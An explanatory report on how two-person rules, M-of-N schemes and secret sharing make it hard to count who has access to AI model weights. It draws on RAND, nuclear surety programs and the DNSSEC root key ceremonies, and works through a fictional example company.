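# Two-person rules and the count of people who can reach AI model weights

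## Why a two-person rule makes it hard to say how many people have access

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people for a sensitive act. Banks apply it to safe-deposit boxes and armed forces to nuclear weapons. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to their model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards, so people outside these companies want to know how many people inside can reach them. The rule makes that number hard to state. An engineer who can open the weights only with a colleague's approval has less power than an administrator who can copy them without anyone's approval, but much more than an employee who cannot open them at all. People disagree about whether that engineer has "access", and at a company with many such engineers, most of the total depends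 on the answer.

### Weights, insiders and the demand for a number

A model's weights are a very large set of files, and a copy works as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, explains why they need guarding. Recreating them from scratch requires the training data, algorithms and computing power that went into the model. Among older systems, training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy needs only the computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights themselves may reveal. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked and could not be taken back.

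For that report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed about many threats but largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee with permission to open the files doesn't need to break in. A hostile government or criminal group can bribe or extort such an employee, or have its own agent apply for a job. A hacker who takes over an employee's laptop can also do whatever that employee can do. Each additional person with access therefore gives attackers one more person to recruit and one more account to steal. RAND called reducing the number of people with authorized access a critical part of defending against insiders.

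Outsiders have a further reason to ask how many people have access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the safety policies of twelve developers and lists weight security among the elements they share. But a company cannot responsibly publish everything about how it guards its most valuable files, as RAND accepted. A headcount reveals little about those protections, and it looks easy to compare between companies or from one year to the next at the same company.

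Counting the people who have access to model weights is harder than it looks, as a late-2025 dispute about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, showed. Anthropic's policy at the time listed the kinds of attacker that its security standard for strong models should resist, and left "sophisticated insiders" off the list. It defined these as insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company had nonetheless promised to withstand corporate spies at the cloud companies whose data centers run Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that people at those companies could also count as insiders, which would put such spies outside the promise. Habryka answered that the excluded group would then include some 2,000 to 3,000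 people, while outsiders who had read the policy expected 50 to 100.

Both figures are a critic's unaudited estimates. They differ by at least a factor of twenty, though both come from the same sentence of the same policy. The two sides were also counting different things. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had *authorized* access to the weights. Habryka agreed that almost none did, but pointed out that the policy referred to access to the *machines*, which a data center's staff can physically reach.

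The definition also covers both people with standing access and people who must request it, regardless of who must approve the request. Yet Anthropic had announced in May 2025 that its more than 100 security controls included "two-party authorization for model weight access", a practice it said it had adopted from other security-conscious organizations. So a company can have a two-person rule and still treat people who must ask for access like those who already have it when deciding which insiders it promises to stop.

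### What the rule requires

Saltzer and Schroeder described the idea behind two-person rules in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists "separation of privilege" as one of eight principles for designing secure computers. They wrote that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that needs only one, and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can give the two keys to different programs, organizations or people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the protected information. Their examples were safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command.

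This claim is about single failures, and it doesn't settle how many people to count as having access. Saltzer and Schroeder define access as "the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system", and two key holders acting together clearly have that ability. Saltzer and Schroeder didn't need to decide whether each holder has it separately, because they were designing protections, not reporting how many people have access.

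The computerized version is now called dual authorization, a system setting under which an action runs only after two people approve it. If more than two must approve, it is called multi-party authorization. NIST, the US standards agency, lists dual authorization in its catalogue of security controls as a way to reduce the risk from insiders, and gives "two-person control" as another name for it. Such controls rest on the premise that two authorized people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states this as the general principle but gives no figures to support it. NIST still treats collusion as a risk, and advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to make it harder. It also tells them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

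NIST's catalogue entry requires only the approval of two authorized individuals. Its glossary entry for *dual authorization* is stricter, requiring the "presence and actions" of at least two authorized persons, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. A colleague who approves an engineer's request from a phone meets the catalogue's requirement. To meet the glossary's, the colleague has to be present and know enough to notice that the engineer is copying the wrong files. A company that reports "we use dual authorization" could mean either.

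The counting problem also appears in the glossary entry. NIST writes there that the arrangement is designed to prohibit "individual access" to the resource, which suggests that no individual has access. But the same sentence calls both people "authorized", and most readers would assume that a headcount counts authorized people.

In many arrangements, the two people who act on a given day come from a larger pool. An M-of-N scheme lets any M of N named people act, but no fewer. A vault that opens for any two of five managers is a 2-of-5 scheme. A theft requires M conspirators, who can be any of the N people, so a company that adds names weakens the scheme even if M stays the same.

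A person has *sole access* if they can obtain the weights without any act by another person, and *joint access* if they can obtain them only when at least one other person also acts. Both terms describe what a person can do, which may differ from what the permission list shows. An engineer who officially needs a partner but can edit the approval settings has sole access. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point with an imaginary user, O'Hara, and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could get at the file, one must check whether O'Hara may read it, whether O'Hara may change the list of those who may read it, whether O'Hara may change who controls that list, and so on up.

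### How many is too many

In 2024, RAND reported that its experts particularly disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, which makes the exact counting rule matter more. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND did not take a side, although its benchmarks cap certain kinds of access. It suggested that better software would ease the tradeoff, because each person given access reduces security less if researchers work through an interface that makes it hard to copy the full weights.

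In describing this disagreement, RAND did not specify whether the number includes people who need a second person's approval. Some of the experts may therefore have disagreed more than they thought, or less. A limit in the "low tens" is drastic if it covers everyone who can request a session, but fairly mild if it covers only those who can act alone.

Later work does not appear to have settled the matter. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It recommends dividing up that knowledge so that fewer people hold all of it, but for the weights themselves it builds on the 2024 framework and does not replace it. Others are working on SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In *The Security Level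 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force describes a collaboration of more than 50 participants on a roadmap and a standard, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is presented as a first revision. The 2024 split is best read as a record of what experts thought then, with no agreed figure yet to replace it.

### One company, counted twice

A fictional AI company, the example developer, makes the difficulty concrete. The company is invented, and every figure worked out from it, here and later, is this report's own arithmetic. Its access list looks like this:

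| Group | People | What one of them needs in order to reach the weights | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrators | 3 | Nothing further | Sole |
| Researchers and engineers | 40 | Approval from any one of the other 39, which opens a time-limited session | Joint |
| Holders of backup key shares | 7 | Two more of the seven, since any 3 shares restore the key | Joint |

Nobody is in two groups, so the list has 50 names. The researchers and engineers form a 2-of-40 scheme, and the backup key is a 3-of-7 scheme. This starting roster is based on the assumption that nobody in the second or third group can get around the need for a partner.

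Suppose a journalist asks the company how many people have access to the weights. The head of security can answer "three", because only three people could copy them on their own. Each of the other 47 would first have to deceive, recruit or threaten somebody else, and the company has spent money and effort to make that necessary. If the count included those 47 people, it would be 50 with or without the two-person rule, so the company could remove the rule tomorrow and still report the same number.

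The head of security can also answer "fifty". The company has given 50 people an account, a right to approve or a share of a key that forms part of a working route to the weights. An intelligence service looking for employees to approach would want all 50 names, and so would the company's own investigators after a theft. On this view, "three" is a useful count of the people who need no accomplice, but a reader told that three people "have access" would be surprised to learn about the other 47.

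Both answers are true, but the difference between them matters. An expert who wants access limited to the low tens of people would be satisfied with a count of three and alarmed by a count of fifty, even though the company is the same. Someone could also get 43 by counting the researchers and engineers, because they may open sessions every week, but not the backup key holders, who may never use their shares.

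What separates these totals is how to treat people with joint access, and there are three possible answers. They are full holders, and each counts as one. They are not holders at all, and each counts as zero. Or they are partial holders, and each counts as some fraction. All three fit into one expression:

count = 3 + 40a + 7b

Here *a* is the weight given to each researcher or engineer and *b* the weight given to each holder of a key share, both between 0 and 1. The count is 3 if both weights are 0 and 50 if both are 1. Counting everyone with joint access as half a person gives 26.5. The two weights need not be equal, since a researcher needs one willing colleague out of 39 and a share holder needs two out of six.

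## How nuclear weapons handling treats each member of a pair

The US armed forces faced this counting question long before AI companies did. Their two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the Two-Person Concept, comes with a screening program for the people who work under it. Each member of a pair must go through the checks and counts as one person, so both weights in the formula are 1. Escorted visitors are not counted.

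### Who can form a pair

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), or Instruction 91-104, sets out the rules. Each unit identifies its no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Service members who break the main rules can be prosecuted under military law.

Each member of a two-person team must be certified as reliable, know the safety requirements of the task, have finished the training and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". NIST's stricter definition of dual authorization includes the same requirement.

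Some pairs are forbidden even though each member may work in the zone. An interim certification lets someone start work before their background investigation is complete. Two people who have only interim certifications may not form a team, but either may work with a fully certified colleague. Suppose ten of the example developer's 40 researchers and engineers were new hires still awaiting checks. A rule like the Air Force's would forbid 45 of the 780 possible pairs without reducing the headcount of 40.

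The Air Force also bars interim-certified pilots from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. This implies that a fully certified pilot can fly one alone, so the two-person rule has exceptions even for nuclear weapons.

People who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with anyone inside it. Otherwise a guard could let in one technician and claim that the two made up the pair. Someone who doesn't qualify for a team, such as a repair worker without the certification, may enter only for a specific task and only with a two-person team as escort. A single escort would have nobody checking them, because the visitor can't judge what the escort is doing.

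A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. The Air Force doesn't count a brief lapse as a violation if nobody could have done anything wrong during it, and it lets a member of a larger team use a lavatory out of sight if there is no way to reach the weapon from there. Teams may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count as one.

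The U.S. Air Force has since incorporated these rules into a longer instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended April 2022), which keeps most of them nearly word for word and tightens a few. A commander must now authorize each team member, and a supervisor must verify that the person qualifies. Escorts "must" be able to detect a wrong act, where the older text used "should".

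However, the stated aim became more modest. In 2013 the purpose of the Two-Person Concept was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorized act. In the newer text, it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The newer wording is easier to believe, since an inattentive partner can always miss something. AI companies might want to cite nuclear practice to show that a member of a pair can do nothing alone, but the Air Force now makes a weaker promise than that.

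The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing and building the weapons, words its rule more carefully. Its *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is meant to ensure that no one person alone has "unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive. This allows each person to have restricted access, which fairly describes what the example developer's 40 researchers and engineers have.

### Why some knowledge disqualifies a partner

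The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from joining a two-person team that could give them access to a nuclear weapon, because of what they know. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's label for sensitive information about how someone could deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon without authorization, including "bypass scenarios", or ways around the safeguards.

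The directive doesn't explain the ban, but the likely reason is that a partner may be unable to stop someone who has both types of access. A partner protects the weapon by noticing a wrong act, and someone who has studied how to defeat the safeguards might know an act that looks harmless or is too quick for anybody to intervene. Either type of access is tolerable by itself, because a specialist who never gets near a weapon can't use the weakness they know about, and a technician who works on the weapon every week doesn't know what to try.

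The restrictions on working in pairs increase with a person's knowledge and access. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for the screening program, defines "technical knowledge" as knowledge that would let someone seriously harm a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss. People with that knowledge may work in pairs, but they need a higher security clearance than colleagues who only move the weapons. People with Sigma 14 access may not work in such pairs.

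Enforcing the ban requires another list. The Department of Defense notifies the military services when it learns that their staff have received Sigma 14 access, and the services must track the resulting limits on those people's assignments. The U.S. Air Force also excludes anyone whose personnel record carries the code "M". The Air Force cites its instruction on unauthorized-launch studies for details, so the code presumably marks people who learned similar information from such studies.

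AI companies employ people in a comparable position, such as security testers who have learned how to defeat the approval software. A headcount based on permissions would leave out any tester who lacks permission to open the weights. By analogy with the nuclear rules, companies could record such people separately and keep them from acting as half of a pair.

### Launch crews as an M-of-N scheme

Each squadron of Minuteman III missiles, the land-based US nuclear missiles, has five launch control centers, each staffed by two officers. To cast their center's single vote, both officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. A launch normally takes votes from two centers, so the arrangement is a 2-of-5 scheme whose members are crews, and each crew is a 2-of-2 scheme.

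So a launch takes four people, who must make up two complete crews. Four officers from four different centers can't cast a single vote. Of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten officers on duty, only 10 give two complete crews (again this report's own arithmetic), and even those four officers would need codes from higher command. Saying that a launch "needs four of ten" would greatly overstate the number of possible conspiracies.

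The Department of Defense puts missile crew members in "critical" positions, the more sensitive of its two grades, even though none of the ten can launch anything alone. Abrams (1991) explains in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the Navy used the same label for submarine crew members who "together with others" can cause the launch or use of a weapon.

During maintenance at a launch control center, the U.S. Air Force allows one qualified person to watch a door alone if the critical components have been removed, two combination locks secure the entrance, and nobody knows both combinations. The watcher may know one combination and the maintenance team the other, or the team may split both combinations among its members. In the second case, the watcher knows neither combination and can't open the door, but must still hold the certification.

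### Who counts as having access

The Personnel Reliability Program is the screening program behind all these certifications. For this program, the Department of Defense defines access as "the opportunity to tamper with or modify" a weapon, one of its critical components or certain launch-control material. Like the Air Force's definition of a violation, this definition is based on opportunity. However, a person escorted or observed by certified people who can detect unauthorized actions "is not considered to have access".

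In practice, the exception covers outsiders whom certified staff are watching. The Defense Department's table of positions describes missile maintenance staff, weapon handlers and transport crews as having access, although they work under the two-person rule. If the exception were taken literally, almost no one who handles a weapon would have access, because each member of a working pair is observed by a certified partner who can detect unauthorized actions.

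Visitors and team members are both watched, but they get different treatment because the escorts don't depend on a visitor for anything. If a visitor turns out to be hostile, two qualified people are still there to step in, whereas only one remains if a team member is hostile. A team member can also remove the obstacle facing their partner by looking away or agreeing to help, which a visitor can't do.

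The list also includes people who have no access even by the department's own definition. Staff who control entry to nuclear weapons areas and armed guards assigned to protect the weapons hold "controlled" positions, the lower of the two grades. They need certification because they can let other people in, while clerks and cooks in the same unit do not need it. Commanders must keep certified positions to the minimum the mission requires, and certifying officials review the need for each position every year.

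The Energy Department's parallel scheme, the Human Reliability Program, defines access more broadly. *§ 712.3 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes closeness to a nuclear explosive that allows someone to steal, damage or tamper with it "in spite of any controls". This could mean anyone close enough to do harm, whether or not there are controls, or only those whom the existing controls would fail to stop. On either reading, an escort doesn't automatically exclude a visitor from the definition, as it does at the Defense Department. The two departments, which are responsible for the same weapons, could therefore classify the same visitor differently.

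Under the Defense Department's approach, the list would include all 50 people at the example developer, including any backup key holders who never use their shares. A guard with keys to the server room would bring the total to 51. An outside auditor who watched two staff members run a session would not be listed. These figures come from this report's own application of the nuclear rules.

The nuclear list identifies the people the military must vet and keep watching, which is a narrower purpose than answering the journalist's question about who can reach the weights. Being on the list does not imply that a person could steal a warhead alone. The list therefore supports counting people with joint access in full when the purpose is vetting. It is less useful for deciding what one published number should mean, partly because it has no separate category for people who can act alone. The nuclear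 rules are meant to ensure that nobody can, apart from a few cases such as the single-seat pilot. Under those rules, the access held by the example developer's three storage administrators would be a breach to correct, even if they were listed.

### How many people, and how many lose their certification

Abrams compiled the Defense Department's yearly reports from 1975 to 1990. The program was never small, but the number of people in it fell by almost half over that period. Decertification means removing someone from the program after screening because of new adverse information.

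| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Abrams says the program shrank because there were fewer weapons and storage sites, and because automated security systems needed fewer guards. He thinks the decertification rate fell mostly because of the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Drug abuse was still the most common cause over the whole period, at 30% of cases. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), from the audit office of the US Congress, gives matching figures of about 66,500 people in 1990 and a removal rate below 4% a year. GAO also predicted that further weapons cuts would shrink the program significantly, so these totals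 are a poor guide to its size today.

Screening is thorough by civilian standards. Candidates go through a background investigation, a review of their medical and personnel records and an interview with the official who will certify them. Supervisors and colleagues must then report worrying behavior. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which reprints the Defense Department's manual with additions, also requires every certified service member to take a drug test each calendar year.

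The screening still misses people. Abrams describes two cases at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 of 5,000 service members were certified. One missile fire-control technician killed an elderly couple in 1989, and another shot three people dead in January 1990 before killing himself. Reviews before the killings had found no reason to remove either man. People knew that the second man drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem.

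These failures help explain why the military both vets people and pairs them. If 2.9% of certified people become unfit in a year, independently of one another, then about one random pair in 17 will include at least one unfit person, but only about one in 1,200 will consist of two (this report's arithmetic). Pairing looks very effective on those numbers, but assuming independence is generous because nuclear crews have sometimes broken rules together.

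Decertification is also a poor measure of danger. It covers heavy drinkers, people convicted of crimes and people with a bad attitude to the work, few of whom would try to misuse a weapon. It also leaves out anyone the screening missed. The 1990 figure counts people removed over a year, for reasons that included negligence and poor motivation, so it does not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The figure mainly shows that a list of trusted people needs constant upkeep. At the 1990 rate, the example developer would have to remove one or two of its 50 people from its list each year.

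### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

When someone steals a warhead, it is missing from its guarded storage place, though the military doesn't always notice quickly. In August 2007, airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, and nobody realized for 36 hours that the warheads were missing. But there were still only six warheads, and the Air Force got them all back. Someone who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so the company has no missing object to notice, and it can't recover the copy once it has spread.

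Nuclear units also protect components with seals that show when somebody has opened them. A file has no such seal, so any evidence that somebody has read it is in the computer system's logs, which a person with enough control over the system may be able to alter.

A partner's job is also harder with model weights. The U.S. Air Force requires crews to follow nuclear safety procedures exactly as written, so a partner who knows the checklist can spot a departure from it. Research on AI models has no such checklist. An engineer who loads the weights to run an experiment may type much the same commands as one who is about to copy them, so a colleague could watch the whole session without seeing anything wrong. No-lone zones are also physically enclosed, while a company may keep working copies of its weights in several data centers and let staff reach them from a laptop.

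A company also can't vet or discipline people as the military does. It can't court-martial an engineer, and it would struggle to justify reading medical records or giving the random polygraph tests that some nuclear staff must accept. Two engineers may therefore be a weaker safeguard than two missile technicians, even under the same written rule.

A no-lone zone depends heavily on people following the rule, and someone whose partner steps out has to stop work voluntarily. A well-built computer system can enforce the rule automatically by keeping the weights locked until a second person approves and closing the session when that person disconnects. It can also record every session, which no human guard does reliably.

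The Air Force's definition of a violation may suit model weights even better than it suits warheads, because someone could copy the weights without leaving a trace. A company might never find proof of a theft, but it can find out whether anyone had the weights open without a partner able to stop them, and treat each such occasion as a violation.

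## Keys split among several people: what each share holder can do

Any three of the example developer's seven share holders can restore the key that decrypts a backup of its weights. Nobody can calculate the key from two shares, so this protection, unlike a no-lone zone, doesn't depend on people following a rule. The outcome is less certain once three people agree to act, because it depends on where the key goes next.

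### How Shamir's scheme splits a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks this takes 462 locks, because each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

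Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks. In the simplest case, it relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose a company wants to split the number 11 among Ana, Ben and Cleo so that any two of them can recover it. The company does every calculation modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

1. The company picks a random slope between 0 and 16. Here it picks 5, which gives the line 11 + 5x.
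2. It works out the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 16, 21 and 26, which become 16, 4 and 9 modulo 17.
3. It gives 16 to Ana, 4 to Ben and 9 to Cleo, and destroys its record of the line.

Ana and Ben can recover the secret by comparing their shares. The line goes from 16 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2, a change of −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from Ana's share gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Ana and Cleo can do the same. Their shares differ by −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5.

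Ana alone knows only that the line has height 16 at x = 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope: a secret of 0 would mean a slope of 16, a secret of 1 a slope of 15, and so on. Since the company picked the slope at random, all 17 secrets are equally likely, and Ana can guess no better than a stranger. A scheme that needs three people uses a parabola instead of a line, and real keys use a much larger range of numbers, but the argument is the same.

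This is a stronger guarantee than an approval setting, because an administrator may be able to edit the setting but can't turn one share into a key. But the guarantee covers only the number of shares, and one person can hold several. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Any three executives could then sign a check together, and the president could sign one alone. An AI company with such a scheme could truthfully say that its backup needs three shares, even if one person could open it alone.

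Staff departures can also raise the count. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only if the executive makes it inaccessible even to themselves. If one of the example developer's seven share holders left with a copy and a replacement received a new share, eight people would hold shares. The company could give the seven current holders new shares of the same key that can't be combined with the old ones. But any three people who still had old shares could rebuild the key, so the company might also have to change the key.

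### Where the key goes when people use it

In the most basic design, the holders enter their shares on a computer, which reassembles the key. Shamir described a check-signing device of this kind. It accepts any three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the signature key and later destroys it. Shamir wrote that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it contains no secret between uses. It must still be protected from tampering, because someone who altered it beforehand could save the key and then use it alone, without ever having held a share. The computer that creates the shares poses the same danger, since it has the whole key at the start.

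A hardware security module can use a key without anyone having to reassemble it from shares. According to *Signing the root in public* (2025), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key, uses it internally, and can destroy it automatically if it detects tampering. In a quorum design, the module works only after M of N people have authenticated themselves, for example with smart cards. M dishonest card holders could use the key while they had the module, but they couldn't take the key away with them.

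Threshold decryption never assembles the key. Each holder uses their own share to calculate a partial result for one particular file, and a computer combines M of these results to decrypt it. For example, suppose that decrypting a file means raising 8 to the power of the secret, 11, modulo 103. (Powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps with this modulus, so the shares can be modulo 17.) Ana's share is 16, so she calculates 8¹⁶, which is 13. Ben's is 4, so he calculates 8⁴, which is 79. The secret equals twice Ana's share minus Ben's, modulo 17, so the computer squares 13 and divides by 79, modulo 103. This gives 23, which equals 8¹¹.

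The computer now has the number it needs for this file, but it has never had the secret or either share. With numbers this small, anyone could work out Ana's share from 13, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical. The same idea works for digital signatures. In March 2026, Allen of the software developer Blockchain Commons described a signature system in which a complete private key never exists in one place, but called it the project's "most experimental layer".

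| Design | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key reassembled on a computer | One holder can do nothing with a share. M holders can rebuild the key on any computer. | Whoever controls the computer has the whole key. | Each holder again has only a share, but anyone who saved the key needs no partner. |
| Hardware module with a quorum | One holder can do nothing with a card. M holders also need to reach the module. | M holders can use the key but can't extract it. | The holders need a new quorum once the module is off. |
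| Threshold decryption | One holder can do nothing with a share. M holders who extract and pool their shares can calculate the key. | Each holder can help decrypt one file or refuse. | A holder needs new partial results from others for the next file. |

All three designs protect the key better than they protect the weights. Decryption produces a readable copy of the weights, and whoever controls the computer that receives it can copy it, whether or not that person holds a share. A share holder can refuse to take part in the next decryption, but this doesn't remove copies that already exist.

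The size of the weights creates another weakness. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, far more than a company would want to pass through a hardware module. The company would more likely encrypt the weights with an ordinary file key, and use the module or the share holders only to unlock that key. The computer that loads the weights would then hold the whole file key, even though nobody had ever assembled the key that protects the file key.

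### How many groups can act, and how many losses lock everyone out

A minimal group is a set of people who can obtain the weights together, but not if any one of them drops out. In a 3-of-7 scheme, any three people form a minimal group, so there are (7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 such groups. Each person belongs to 15 of them. If five holders lose their shares, only two shares remain and nobody can restore the key. In general, the key in an M-of-N scheme becomes unrecoverable after N − M + 1 shares are lost.

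| Scheme | Minimal groups | People needed for a theft | Losses that lock everyone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-7 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 35 | 3 | 5 |
| 4-of-7 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| 7-of-7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Raising M makes theft harder but loss easier. If the example developer moved from 3-of-7 to 5-of-7, a thief would need two more accomplices, but three lost shares would be enough to destroy the backup. Lowering N involves a similar tradeoff. A 3-of-5 scheme has 10 possible groups of three share holders instead of 35, but losing three shares would destroy the backup, compared with five in the 3-of-7 scheme.

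The number of minimal groups is a poor measure of security on its own. A 2-of-7 scheme and a 5-of-7 scheme both have 21, although it takes two conspirators to defeat the first and five to defeat the second. A company reporting the strength of its scheme would do better to publish M and N.

Shamir suggested balancing the two risks by setting N to 2M − 1, as in a 4-of-7 scheme. The owner can then lose three shares and still recover the key, while a thief with three of the remaining four can't. By that standard, the example developer's 3-of-7 scheme favors availability over secrecy. Holders can also block recovery by refusing to use their shares, and this takes as many holders as it would if they had lost them. Shamir saw this as useful for groups whose members distrust one another, since a large enough minority can veto an action.

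### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds digital signatures that let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. These signatures form a chain that starts from a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, manages the key as part of a set of functions called IANA. It uses the key about four times a year, in a recorded ceremony with outside witnesses.

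The key stays in hardware modules that must meet FIPS 140, NIST's standard for cryptographic hardware. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to activate one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what each of them holds. There are two sites, and each has its own staff of safe controllers and its own Crypto Officers:

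| Role | People per site | What one person holds | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 | Entry to the safe room with a witness, and a guard key for the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness | At least 2 | Entry to the safe room with an administrator | 1 |
| Safe controller, equipment | 2 | The combination to the safe containing the modules | 1 |
| Safe controller, credentials | 2 | The combination to the safe containing the deposit boxes | 1 |
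| Crypto Officer | 7 | A metal key to one deposit box, which contains smart cards | 3 |

The Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for the organizations that run the root. Between ceremonies an officer has only the metal key, because the smart cards stay in the safe. All the cards use the same PIN, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints in full, so security depends on the locks. The policy also requires enough officers to stay after authenticating, while the module is active.

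Seven more volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, serve both sites. Each keeps a share of a key that decrypts backups of the root key. Any five can reassemble the decryption key, but they would still need the encrypted backups, which are in the equipment safes. Davies (2010) explained in *Trusted Community Representatives*, a message written as the system was being set up, that neither kind of volunteer can do anything with their piece alone.

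IANA's documents don't make clear whether a Crypto Officer has access. The practice statement lists officers among the trusted roles, which it describes as people who "have access to or control operations" that could affect the key. Under the procedure, however, an officer is "not granted access to any tier" of the building and needs an escort at all times. IANA avoids having to choose by publishing a roster, *Trusted Community Representatives*, which names all 14 Crypto Officers and seven Recovery Key Share Holders, with their roles. An AI company might not want to give spies a list of names, but it could publish the number of people in each role.

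IANA also says it designed the combinations of people so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million. It doesn't show the calculation. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 266. For each of the other four positions, the chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 9.75%. Multiplying all five probabilities gives about 1 in 2.9 million (this report's arithmetic), which fits the claim.

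The claim holds only narrowly, though. The rules set a minimum of two administrators and two witnesses but no maximum. With four of each, the chance would rise to about 1 in 810,000 and the claim would fail. IANA also gives no evidence for the 5%, and the multiplication assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'.

Most of the protection in this calculation comes from the staff who control the rooms and safes. The example developer also has a 3-of-7 scheme, but it lacks the other four positions. On IANA's assumption, the chance that it has at least three dishonest share holders is 1 in 266, so using the same threshold isn't enough to reach the one-in-a-million figure.

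The officers are also less necessary than the table suggests. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if too few officers can attend before the current signatures expire, officers can send in their metal keys if there is time, or staff may drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards. Kolkman, then a Crypto Officer, explains in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (2015) that the modules and cards are in the same building so that staff can do this. Kolkman also describes a second job for the officers, which is to check the boxes and sealed bags for signs of forced opening.

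So four staff members with a drill could do what normally takes seven people. On the same 5% assumption, the chance of a dishonest person in each of those four positions is about 1 in 11,000 (again this report's arithmetic). They would struggle to hide the break-in, because every entry to the building is logged and filmed and the officers would find the damaged boxes. Detection helps with a signing key, which the operator can replace after a theft, but it would help much less with stolen model weights.

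### Whether there should be another way in

Emergency routes exist because quorums sometimes fail. According to a timeline from the network operators' group NOG.fi, the pandemic kept the root key's volunteers from travelling in 2020 and 2021, which delayed preparations for a new key planned for 2021. The operator later had to abandon a replacement key because its hardware was nearing the end of its life. The timeline dates the first use of the new key to October 11, 2026.

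Shares can also be lost without anyone noticing, especially if they go unused for years. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires each recovery share holder to prove every year that they still have their card, and to bring it to a ceremony every five years for testing or an update. A company with backup shares needs similar checks. Otherwise, it may discover during an emergency that it needs three of its seven shares to recover the key and only two still work.

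If the recovery share holders can't attend, the root operator can generate a new key and publish it. But an AI company that loses the key to its only remaining copy of a model's weights has to train the model again.

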